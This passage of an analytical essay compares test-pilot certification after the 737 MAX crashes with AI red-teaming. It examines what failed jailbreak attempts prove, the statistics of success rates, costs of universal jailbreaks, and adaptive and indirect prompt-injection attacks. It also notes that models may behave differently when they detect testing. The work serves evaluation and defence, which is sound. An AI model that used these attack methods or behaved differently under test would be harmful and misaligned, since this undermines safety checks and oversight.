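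*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* reports that surprise also slowed the pilots down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that even when the pilots expected the event, they took substantially longer to respond than the times in the FAA's guidance. A familiar drill therefore produced the right actions, but more slowly than the guidance implied.

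Part of the explanation may be that startled pilots have less attention left for working out what is wrong. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* measured how quickly pilots reacted to sounds while they dealt with simulated events. Pilots who were more severely startled reacted more slowly. The pattern did not hold in comparisons between whole scenarios, probably because differences in workload and manual flying mattered more. This suggests that the extra work of sorting through alerts on the MAX could have mattered as much as the initial shock.

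The review also cites three FAA studies of general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines. The pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In the earliest study, *Automation in General Aviation* (1997), Beringer and Harris ran two experiments with four autopilot malfunctions in each. Some were obvious, such as runaway nose-down trim, and others were subtle, such as a slow drift in pitch. I would put less weight on these studies than on the 747 experiment.

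Their subjects were not airline pilots, and a long delay in noticing a slow drift is weak evidence of how soon an airline crew would react to a moving trim wheel.

The four-second assumption had even less evidence to support it. The review's members found no studies supporting the FAA's times. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could assume exactly one second without evidence. Boeing had also not identified MCAS as needing special attention to human factors, so nobody designed tests of whether pilots could deal with it.

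The review's members proposed that manufacturers measure how long pilots realistically take to respond to each failure, with all the alerts it sets off, and that test pilots wait that long before they act. Like the seconds added in a rejected take-off, this would correct for ordinary pilots' slower responses. It would not correct for their difficulty in diagnosing the failure, because a test pilot who waits 12 seconds still knows which checklist to use.

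### Bringing line pilots into the tests

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 128 gave the FAA a year to ensure that manufacturers' operational evaluations use pilots with varying levels of experience from the airlines expected to fly the aircraft, including foreign airlines. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency made this change to its Flight Standardization Board process in late 2021. Regulators had already used airline crews of varying experience to evaluate the MAX's revised procedures and training before it returned to service.

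This corrects the choice of pilots, but mainly at a late stage. The board's evaluations help determine what training pilots need, whereas Boeing had set the hazard rating for MCAS while it was still designing the aircraft. A line pilot who finds a failure confusing during an operational evaluation may prompt better training, but by then the number of sensors is probably hard to change.

Under Section 119, before the FAA certifies a new airliner, the manufacturer would have to show that its design rests on realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. The assumptions would have to be supported by tests, analysis or another technical method and take account of the scientific consensus. But under the U.S. Code, this duty begins only on the day after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review of existing assumptions. Congress told the FAA to start the review within 30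 days, but it set no deadline for the regulations and let the FAA decide which of the review's recommendations needed them.

By March 2025, the FAA had published guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path, which it described as a step towards meeting some of section 119's requirements. In its account of the reforms, the FAA mentioned no regulations that would bring the response-time duty into force, and it is unclear whether the duty applies in 2026. The FAA says it now looks more closely at manufacturers' assumptions about pilots, including their response times. That is useful, but weaker than a legal bar on certifying an aircraft without the evidence.

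The law also doesn't specify which pilots are representative. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) notes that existing guidance let manufacturers assume a qualified crew trained on the equipment, but the association found no further guidance on what "qualified" meant. It called for a method of choosing pilots that considers their language, culture, body size, training and flying experience. It also wanted manufacturers to measure response times with representative pilots in a representative environment, which would address both faults in the MAX tests.

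The association, which represents manufacturers, proposed that the industry develop these methods itself. In December 2025 it sent regulators in the United States, the European Union, Canada and Brazil a further report, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests*. The report is not binding, so its effect will depend on whether regulators adopt it.

### Line pilots as proxies

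Line pilots in a simulator are better proxies than test pilots, but they are still proxies. One difficulty is that a small group can miss the pilots who would do badly. Suppose one line pilot in 20 would respond dangerously slowly to some failure. A random group of 18 would include none of these pilots about 40 per cent of the time, and the manufacturer would then see 18 good results.

The groups are not random samples either, since pilots usually volunteer. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study of 20 volunteer crews from a major US airline. Nine crews without special training faced failures like those in past high-altitude accidents and averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 met the FAA's standard for an airline transport pilot. Given the small sample and the spread of scores, the average for all such crews could plausibly be between about 2.1 and 3.2. We therefore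 cannot tell from the study whether the airline's average crew without special training would meet the standard, and we can conclude even less about crews at other airlines.

Volunteers also know they are in a test. In its 777-9 trials, Boeing did not tell the airline crews what it was testing, which removes some of a test pilot's advantage. But people in a simulator expect something to fail, although nothing does on most passenger flights. Even the pilots in the 747 experiment knew they were in a study, so its results may understate how badly surprise affects a crew in service.

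The people running a test can weaken it further. Majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported in December 2020 that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests during the MAX's recertification. Those tests were meant to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

For these reasons, the Joint Authorities Technical Review seems right to emphasise design. Its chair wrote that certification should favour aircraft that remove or reduce hazards by design and depend as little as possible on the pilot's response. If MCAS had compared the aircraft's two sensors and shut down when they disagreed, the crews would still have faced false readings and a shaking column, but MCAS would not also have been pushing the nose down.

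## From a failed attack to a safe system

When a red team fails to break an AI system, its developer would like to conclude that adversaries will fail too. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. The testers tried to break the system and could not.
2. The testers were at least as able, patient, well informed and motivated as any adversary.
3. The released system is the one they tested.
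4. Therefore, no adversary will break the released system.

A test report can establish the first premise if someone judged the results correctly. The developer largely controls whether the third holds. The second is much harder to support because it compares the testers with people nobody has assessed. The testers would also need to be better than the average adversary, since one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with everyone else.

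Even if all three premises were true, an adversary might still get lucky, because two people of equal skill who work equally hard do not always get the same result. A more careful conclusion would be that each adversary has a small chance of success. The system's safety then depends on how small that chance is and how many adversaries there are.

### Which results carry over to other people

Suppose that a person's chance of success at a task rises with skill and with effort, whether the task is landing an aircraft or breaking a safeguard. If someone succeeds, then anyone more skilled who tries at least as hard could probably succeed too. If someone fails, then anyone less skilled who tries no harder would probably fail too. Test pilots are usually more skilled than line pilots, while red-teamers may be less skilled than some adversaries. This gives four results:

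| Result | Pass or fail | What it suggests about others |
|---|---|---|
| The test pilot completes the manoeuvre | Pass | Little about line pilots, whose chance may be much lower |
| The test pilot cannot complete it | Fail | Line pilots would probably fail too |
| The red team breaks the system | Fail | Stronger adversaries could probably break it too |
| The red team cannot break the system | Pass | Weaker adversaries would probably fail too, but stronger ones might not |

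In both fields, an aircraft or AI system that fails its test would also fail with the people who matter most, but a pass does not show that it would be safe with them. A pass would mean more if the test pilot were less skilled or the red team were more skilled. A red team's pass still has some value, because many adversaries are probably weaker than a professional tester.

A recent test with AI models as the attackers shows that a weaker attacker's failure may be poor evidence that a stronger one would fail. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated computer network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Three OpenAI models attacked it with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over the network in every attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every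 run they completed, without human help.

Effort works in the same way as skill. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success on each day of work. A tester who stops after ten days will fail about 90 per cent of the time, while an equally skilled adversary who continues for 300 days will succeed about 95 per cent of the time. The meaning of a pass therefore depends on how much time and money the testers put in. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and broke two of them for under $300 each. The other two withstood FAR.AI's methods and budget, but a richer attacker might get further.

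### Imitating a weaker person and a stronger one

A skilled person can partly imitate a less skilled one. Test pilots do this when they delay a correction or make a deliberate mistake, which brings the result closer to what a less skilled pilot would get. A red-teamer could similarly use only well-known methods and give up after an afternoon, which would give some idea of what a bored teenager might achieve.

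A red-teamer can't imitate a more skilled attacker, because doing so would require that attacker's skill. A red-teamer also learns less from failing than a test pilot learns from succeeding. A pilot who barely managed a landing usually knows it and can report it in a rating, but a red-teamer whose attacks all failed has little way to tell how close they came to a jailbreak.

Developers can make up some of the difference by giving testers advantages that most adversaries lack. They can explain how the safeguards work, which saves testers the time an outsider would spend finding out, and they can give testers more access. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises and found that experts sometimes received versions of a model without its guardrails. Developers who used one language model to attack another usually needed full access to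 the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

A developer can also have the red team attack the system with some safeguards switched off. If the red team cannot break this weakened system, the complete one should withstand somewhat stronger attackers. This assumes that the missing safeguards would only have added protection. That is usually reasonable, but Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are secure individually can be vulnerable in combination. They also note that a secure system can contain insecure components, so breaking the weakened system is only weak evidence that the complete one is insecure.

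It is hard to say how much attacker skill these advantages are worth. For example, if the developer switched off a filter for the test, no one knows how much more skilled an attacker would have to be to do as well with the filter on. Inside knowledge probably helps most when a strong adversary's main advantage is time, because it lets the testers skip work that the adversary would have to do. It helps less when the adversary's advantage is an idea that no one on the team would think of.

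A developer can at least measure how well its red team finds known weaknesses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. If the red team cannot elicit the behaviour from that model, its failure to elicit it from the real target is weak evidence that the target is incapable of it.

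Kaur's argument also requires the red team's chance of breaking an acceptably safe system. Suppose one team would break an unsafe system 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. A failed attack by this team is nine times as likely against the acceptable system, so it is good evidence of safety. Suppose a second team also breaks unsafe systems 90 per cent of the time, but breaks acceptable ones 85 per cent of the time. Its failure is only 1.5 times as likely against an acceptable system. Five separate failures by the second team would be weaker evidence than one failure by the first. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations. Real rates are scarce because almost no laboratory reports how its testers did against a positive control.

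### Thirty testers and a thousand adversaries

Suppose the second premise is true, and every adversary is exactly as good as the testers. Thirty testers attack the system independently, and all fail. If each had a chance *p* of success, the chance that all 30 would fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on each similar attacker's chance of success is therefore about 9.5 per cent.

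A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials and gives 10 per cent. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), engineers have long used the same reasoning, called zero-failure testing, for expensive products that they can test only a few times.

The true chance of a successful attack could be far below the upper bound and still be too high. If each of 1,000 independent adversaries has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Thirty testers with the same chance would all fail 97 per cent of the time, so a developer could easily see a perfect test result for a system that adversaries will more likely than not break.

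More testers would help, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. To lower the upper bound to 0.1 per cent, a developer would need 2,995 independent testers who all failed. To show that 1,000 adversaries together have less than a 5 per cent chance of any success, it would need about 58,000.

A real test also contains far fewer independent trials than requests. Kaur argues that when an expert sends a hundred requests and bases each on the answers so far, the whole campaign is one trial. A second independent trial would require a different person to start over without knowing what the first had learned. On this view, the contractor that sent over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 carried out one trial, or a few if its staff worked separately. After one failed trial, the 95 per cent upper bound on a similar attacker's chance of success is 95 per cent.

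That bound is weak because it leaves out everything else the developer knows, such as how the safeguards work or how earlier models fared. With that knowledge, a developer may reasonably believe that the chance is much lower. But then most of the confidence comes from that knowledge, and the developer should say so instead of citing the number of requests.

For ordinary use, a small test can show more than whether anything went wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, even when that probability was tiny. The highest probability in a set of requests grew predictably with the size of the set, which let them forecast rare failures for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

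*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar test with 7,725 requests, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. The researchers used 30 per cent of the requests to predict the worst results among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were reliable. But the two sets came from the same source, whereas adversaries deliberately look for requests unlike those the developer has tested. As Kaur notes, a clean result on one kind of request sets no limit on the harm from another kind unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

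### Shared blind spots and shared methods

The calculation with 30 testers assumes that their failures are independent, which is unlikely if they have the same training and try the same things. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing is in English only and that most AI experts overlook the risk from insiders. If testers work only in English, their failures reveal little about attacks in other languages, however many testers there are.

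A rough statistical correction for this divides the number of testers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 30 testers come from three firms with ten each. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 16 independent testers, and the upper bound rises from 9.5 to about 17 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as between five and six, and the bound rises to about 42 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between red-teamers' results, so it is hard to say which bound is closer to the truth.

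Adversaries are not independent either. If 1,000 adversaries work in 100 groups of ten, and everyone in a group tries the same thing, they amount to only 100 independent attackers. If each group has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for 1,000 independent adversaries with the same individual chance. But if a successful group publishes its method, all 1,000 adversaries may be able to use it, which can make the first success much more harmful.

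An attack that works on one company's model may also work on another's. Sinha and colleagues mention that researchers told OpenAI about a technique for extracting training data, and OpenAI fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness.

### More than one kind of skill

The table above assumes that we can rank people by skill. This is a fair simplification for pilots, who all do much the same job, but attacking an AI system can involve several different jobs. Sinha and colleagues discuss a review of 69 papers on red-teaming ordinary computer systems and 99 on red-teaming AI. None of the 69 described an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 described scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting flaws in ordinary software.

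Suppose a red team is excellent at jailbreaks and poor at breaking into computers, while an adversary has the opposite strengths, so neither is stronger overall. If the red team fails, the developer learns little about whether the adversary could steal a vetted customer's password and use a version of the model with looser safeguards. The developer would have to assess each route into the system separately, with testers who are skilled at it.

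This also bears on the third premise, because the released system includes user accounts, payment systems and connections to other software, which a test of the model alone leaves out. The developer may also change the filters or instructions after the test, sometimes in response to the red team's findings. These changes will usually make the system safer, but they can introduce new weaknesses. Even an unchanged model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. Kaur warns that results against a positive control would then overstate the evidence that a failed attack on the real target provides.

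The second premise also gets weaker with time. Before release, the red team may have been as strong as any attacker at the time. But attackers improve. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the leading models that FAR.AI tested in July 2026, and by December the AI Security Institute was reporting that two newer models could take over a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to take over. Unless the developer keeps testing and monitoring after release, a pass applies to a shrinking share of the attackers the system will face.

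### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed under a stated test procedure. Developers use this rate, which looks more informative than a pass or fail, to argue that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence often does not support such comparisons. It sets out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful: the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the estimates must be accurate.

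Many comparisons fail the first condition because the attackers had different numbers of tries. In one study, researchers reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own jailbreak method and 31 per cent for a rival. For each request, they collected 392 answers with their own method and submitted the most promising one for judging, but they submitted a single answer from the rival. If each answer had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98 per cent of the time. The gap in success rates may reflect the number of tries more than the quality of the method.

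Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they reused 160 test requests from another study. In the original study, 31 per cent of the plain requests got an answer judged harmful from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, on the first try. When Chouldechova's team tried each request 50 times, the figure was 83 per cent. The best of the original study's 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88 per cent. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the apparent advantage of the sophisticated methods may have come from repetition.

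The requests can also make a rate inaccurate. The 160 requests were supposed to break the rules of major AI companies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable ones helpfully will get a worse score without being any less safe.

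Finally, the judge that decides which attacks succeeded, often a piece of software, makes mistakes. The expected reported success rate is the true success rate times the share of real successes the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, it reports a success rate of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other.

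*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a real case in which an automatic judge reported many successful jailbreaks, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. According to the paper, simple judges like this one catch about 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly flag about 30 per cent of harmless answers. If 10 out of 1,000 attacks succeed, such a judge will flag about nine of them, along with about 297 harmless answers.

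False alarms make a system look worse than it is. The greater danger for a pass is that the judge misses successful attacks, or that success is defined so narrowly that few attacks qualify. In the contractor's test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic reviewed 11 candidate breaks and counted none of them as breaks. A developer that wants others to rely on a pass should publish the borderline cases so that readers can apply a stricter standard.

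### Is red-teaming for show?

Feffer and colleagues argue that some uses of red-teaming come close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. Their six cases included tests of models from Anthropic, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON. The testers found problematic behaviour in every case, but no developer withheld its model as a result. The developers often gave few details of how they had fixed the problems, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the fixes had worked. They published examples of the testers' findings for only half the cases.

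Releasing a model after finding a flaw may be sensible if the developer has fixed it. The missing details are a more serious problem than the release, because without them outsiders cannot tell a real fix from a cosmetic one. Majumdar and colleagues similarly call red-teaming "performative" unless the developer tracks each problem, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused another.

The six cases are also a small sample from the field's early years, and Feffer and colleagues do not present them as representative. Since then, the Amazon report has led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, a leading model, from the market. But this is little evidence that developers act on their own tests, because outsiders made the finding and the government forced the withdrawal.

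The best reply to the criticism comes from the same six cases, in each of which the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) also acknowledges the scepticism about red-teaming and answers it with case studies from the company's own work. Such experience is good evidence that red teams find real flaws, but not that a product is safe when they find none.

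Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism. An example of harmful behaviour is an "existence proof", which is useful even without a success rate. The finding doesn't depend on whether the testers were independent or as skilled as the adversaries. If a weak tester can find a flaw, a strong adversary probably can too, and the developer knows what to fix.

A pass can be fairly strong evidence, however. Kaur considers a set of 520 test requests and asks whether a model's rate of harmful answers is 1 per cent or half that. If none of the answers is harmful, the result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One harmful answer would also favour the lower rate, because we would expect about five at the higher rate. But if the choice is between 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, no harmful answers would favour the lower rate by only about 1.3 to 1, and one would favour the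 higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

A clean test can therefore be good evidence against common failures, but it is very weak evidence against rare ones. The universal jailbreaks that worry developers most are probably among the rarer failures, at least in the best-defended models. When failures are rare, a developer usually learns more from a red team that breaks the system than from one that does not. But fixing the flaw changes the system, so the red team has to start again, because its earlier failed attacks were on the old version.

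## Competence: how much the tester's skill changes the result

A failed attack is stronger evidence of safety when the attacker is more skilled, so anyone who relies on a test needs to know how skilled the testers were.

### Who counts as qualified

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sets training and experience requirements for its own test pilots in Order 8110.41A (2005). A new test pilot must complete a formal flight-test course within the first year in the job, and one who fails it may lose the post. After that, the pilot takes a refresher course in flight testing every four years, normally has formal flying training every year, and must fly at least 100 hours a year. Before assigning a test, a supervisor should check that the pilot's experience and skill suit the test's difficulty and importance.

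A supervisor can waive the training requirements, for example when there is no money for a course, and a new pilot who is waiting for the formal course can qualify through supervised work with an experienced colleague. The waiver must be in writing and stay with the pilot's records, so that others can check later which training the pilot lacked. According to the order, test pilots may also meet hazards that require "exceptional piloting skill", so the FAA wants its testers to have a level of skill that flying an airliner must not require of line pilots.

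Red-teamers need no licence. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some had no stated requirements for participants, some used crowd workers, and others used licensed professionals or security specialists.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to setting a standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for large-scale risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). These assessors need relevant technical expertise, academic or professional. The developer must give them adequate access,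 which can include the model's internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may forgo outside assessment if the model is proven to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find qualified assessors after reasonable efforts.

The code also covers elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and that match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. This comes close to requiring testers to be as able as adversaries. Without such a requirement, anyone who infers from a tester's failed attack that adversaries would also fail has to assume it. However, it is hard to see how anyone could check compliance, because nobody has measured what those adversaries can do. "Relevant expertise" is also much looser than the FAA's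 requirements. A researcher who had published on AI security but never broken a commercial system might well qualify.

### Skill at what?

Red-teaming draws on at least three kinds of knowledge: many ways of attacking AI models, a dangerous subject such as virology, and how the target system defends itself. Few people are strong in all three.

Test pilots also have to learn their target. Before an FAA pilot flies official tests of a new type, the manufacturer must provide flights in which the pilot qualifies on the aircraft. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes a result that shows the value of such knowledge in AI. The paper's automated attack got past a defence called MELON 76 per cent of the time without any information about it, and 95 per cent of the time with full details.

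Subject knowledge matters more for judging a model's answer than for getting it. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI had pairs of subject experts rate 180 technical requests it planned to use as tests. In chemistry and explosives, the experts partly disagreed about which requests were realistic and harmful, because much of the knowledge requested also has legitimate uses. Red-teamers without such expertise later checked a sample of the models' answers. They could tell whether an answer was specific and relevant, but the study did not assess whether it was correct.

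### One expert against random search

The same study gives the clearest measurement of how much knowledge of attacks helps. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 from the same techniques. They ran all 1,500 against four leading models in July 2026. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it obtained harmful help on at least 75 per cent of the requests in any of five subject areas.

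| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Expert rate divided by random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

The difference is large enough to reverse the result of a small test. If a developer tried fifty random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that all fifty failed, and the developer might conclude that the model was fairly safe. Five of the expert's attacks, picked at random, would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one universal jailbreak.

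All 500 expert attacks came from one person, so they don't show how much experts differ. The red-teamer also had to spread the attacks evenly over 23 basic approaches and did not tailor them to any model. An expert free to concentrate on whatever worked would probably have done better still.

Expertise made no difference to the count for the two models that resisted the attacks. This is evidence in their favour because the same attacks did so well against other models. If we treat the 500 expert attacks as independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of attacks chosen in the same way would be universal jailbreaks against either model.

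However, the automatic judge made universal jailbreaks hard to find. Compared with human checkers, it missed 23.6 per cent of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of failures as successes. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent on average and would not count as universal. In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even an attack that always worked would average only 67 per cent.

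This may help explain why no random attack was universal in biology against any of the four models. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. There is also little sign that the judge missed successes against the strongest models. Human checkers found no real successes in 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models.

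### The price of a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues also express robustness in dollars. Random search cost an average of about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages are the total spending, roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, divided by the number of jailbreaks found.

An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. For that case, the study imagines someone who tries each combination on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker then tests the survivors on about 100 requests each. The expected cost is

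*c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*N*/*W*) × *R*

where *c* is the average price of a request, *s* the share of combinations that survive the first check, *N* the number of combinations in the pool, *W* the expected number that would pass both checks, and *R* a correction for near-duplicates. By this estimate, a jailbreak for a single subject area costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. An attacker who skipped the cheap first check would pay about 5 to 11 times as much. Knowing how to spend a budget is therefore a useful skill too.

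For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *W* is zero, so the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with about 3, following the rule of three. An attacker would then expect to go through about 330 of the 1,000 random combinations, at a cost of about $14,200. If a universal jailbreak exists, they can be 95 per cent confident that finding it this way would cost at least that much.

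"This way" matters because the bound applies only to someone who has FAR.AI's tools and picks combinations at random. For someone choosing as the expert did, the same reasoning would give a bound only about half as high, not counting the expert's pay, because the evidence is 500 failed attacks rather than 1,000. The bound is also on the average cost, and some attackers would succeed for less. If the true success rate were as high as the bound allows, an attacker who spent a tenth of that amount would still succeed almost one time in ten. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, calls the result "not a certificate of safety".

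The larger gap is that the study left out adaptive attacks, which query the target repeatedly and change in response to its answers. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. The excluded methods include the AI Security Institute's automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks. The two zeros in the table are therefore good evidence about people who reuse known methods, but weak evidence about people who study a particular model and adapt their attacks to it.

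### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, show how misleading a test can be when the attacks aren't adapted to the defence. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, usually in tests that used a fixed list of old attacks or weak automated ones. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the success rates rose above 90 per cent. The rate for MetaSecAlign rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. PIGuard was among the most resistant, but attacks on it still succeeded 71 per cent of the time.

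Part of the rise may come from greater effort rather than greater skill, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately placed no tight limit on computing power. Most of the defences were also research proposals, so we cannot tell from the figures how a leading commercial product would fare. Even so, the defences' designers had tested them honestly by the usual methods and reached badly wrong conclusions. They knew their own systems better than anyone, but this helped them little because they had not tried hard to use that knowledge against their own work.

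The study also compared people with software. More than 500 people entered a contest to break some of the same defences, and 29 of its scenarios overlapped with the automated tests. In each of those 29, at least one person succeeded. The automated search, which could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, succeeded in 20.

The result for individuals was much closer. Of the only three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in about 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the software. The crowd's perfect score therefore came from pooling people who could each break different things. A developer who hired only the best of the three would have missed about a quarter of the weaknesses that the crowd found. The comparison favours the crowd, since hundreds of people took part and the software had one run at each scenario, but real adversaries are also numerous.

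### How unevenly skill is spread

A ten-day contest in September 2025 gives a better idea of how testers differ. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the results of 217 active entrants, who attempted up to 11 tasks of increasing difficulty. About 98 per cent solved the introductory task, but only 34 per cent solved the last, which had several layers of defence.

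A third of the active entrants solved every task, but weaker entrants almost never solved the final task. Of the 124 entrants who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the final one. Of the other 93, 46 tried it and only one succeeded. This grouping exaggerates the gap a little, because solving the final task helped people reach ten.

Suppose a developer had hired five of these people to test the system in the final task. The chance of all five failing would have been about 1 per cent if they had been picked at random from the stronger group, and about 95 per cent if they had been picked at random from the weaker group. The developer could truthfully have described either team as five people with experience of breaking AI systems.

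A larger competition tested 13 leading models of 2025 for indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in a source such as an email or web page to make an AI agent act against its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, they generally had to cause the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the data, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that entrants succeeded against every model at least once.

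The low success rates are averages over entrants of very different skill. Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results. If experts made 1 per cent of the attempts on a model and succeeded half the time, while everyone else always failed, the overall rate would be 0.5 per cent. A company worried about experts would want the 50 per cent figure, which it couldn't work out from the overall rate alone.

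The contest run by Nasr and colleagues shows how much the mix of entrants can distort a success rate. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent of submissions succeeded without a defence called Spotlighting and 43.7 per cent succeeded with it. The defence may have made the model weaker, but the two figures seem more likely to reflect different entrants, or the same entrants after some practice.

The organisers also gave entrants information that real attackers would often lack, such as the agent's conversation so far, which makes the competition a harsher test than most real attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes a round as late as August 2026. A contest with larger prizes is testing agents in the form companies sell.

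Dziemian and colleagues then tried a selection of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

This suggests that positive controls have a limit. A team that breaks a weak model has shown some skill, but it may know only methods that fail against strong models. A useful control should be about as well defended as the real target, but well-defended models with known weaknesses are the hardest to find.

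### Telling testers what to look for

A skilled tester can still miss a problem if told to look elsewhere. To measure this effect, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They had an AI model write 100 attacks for each of the resulting 45 sets and ran these against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

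The attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. They succeeded slightly less often when the instructions defined the harm, and more often when the instructions were short or long than when they were of medium length. The kind of harm the instructions asked testers to find mattered almost as much as which model they attacked. A typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model.

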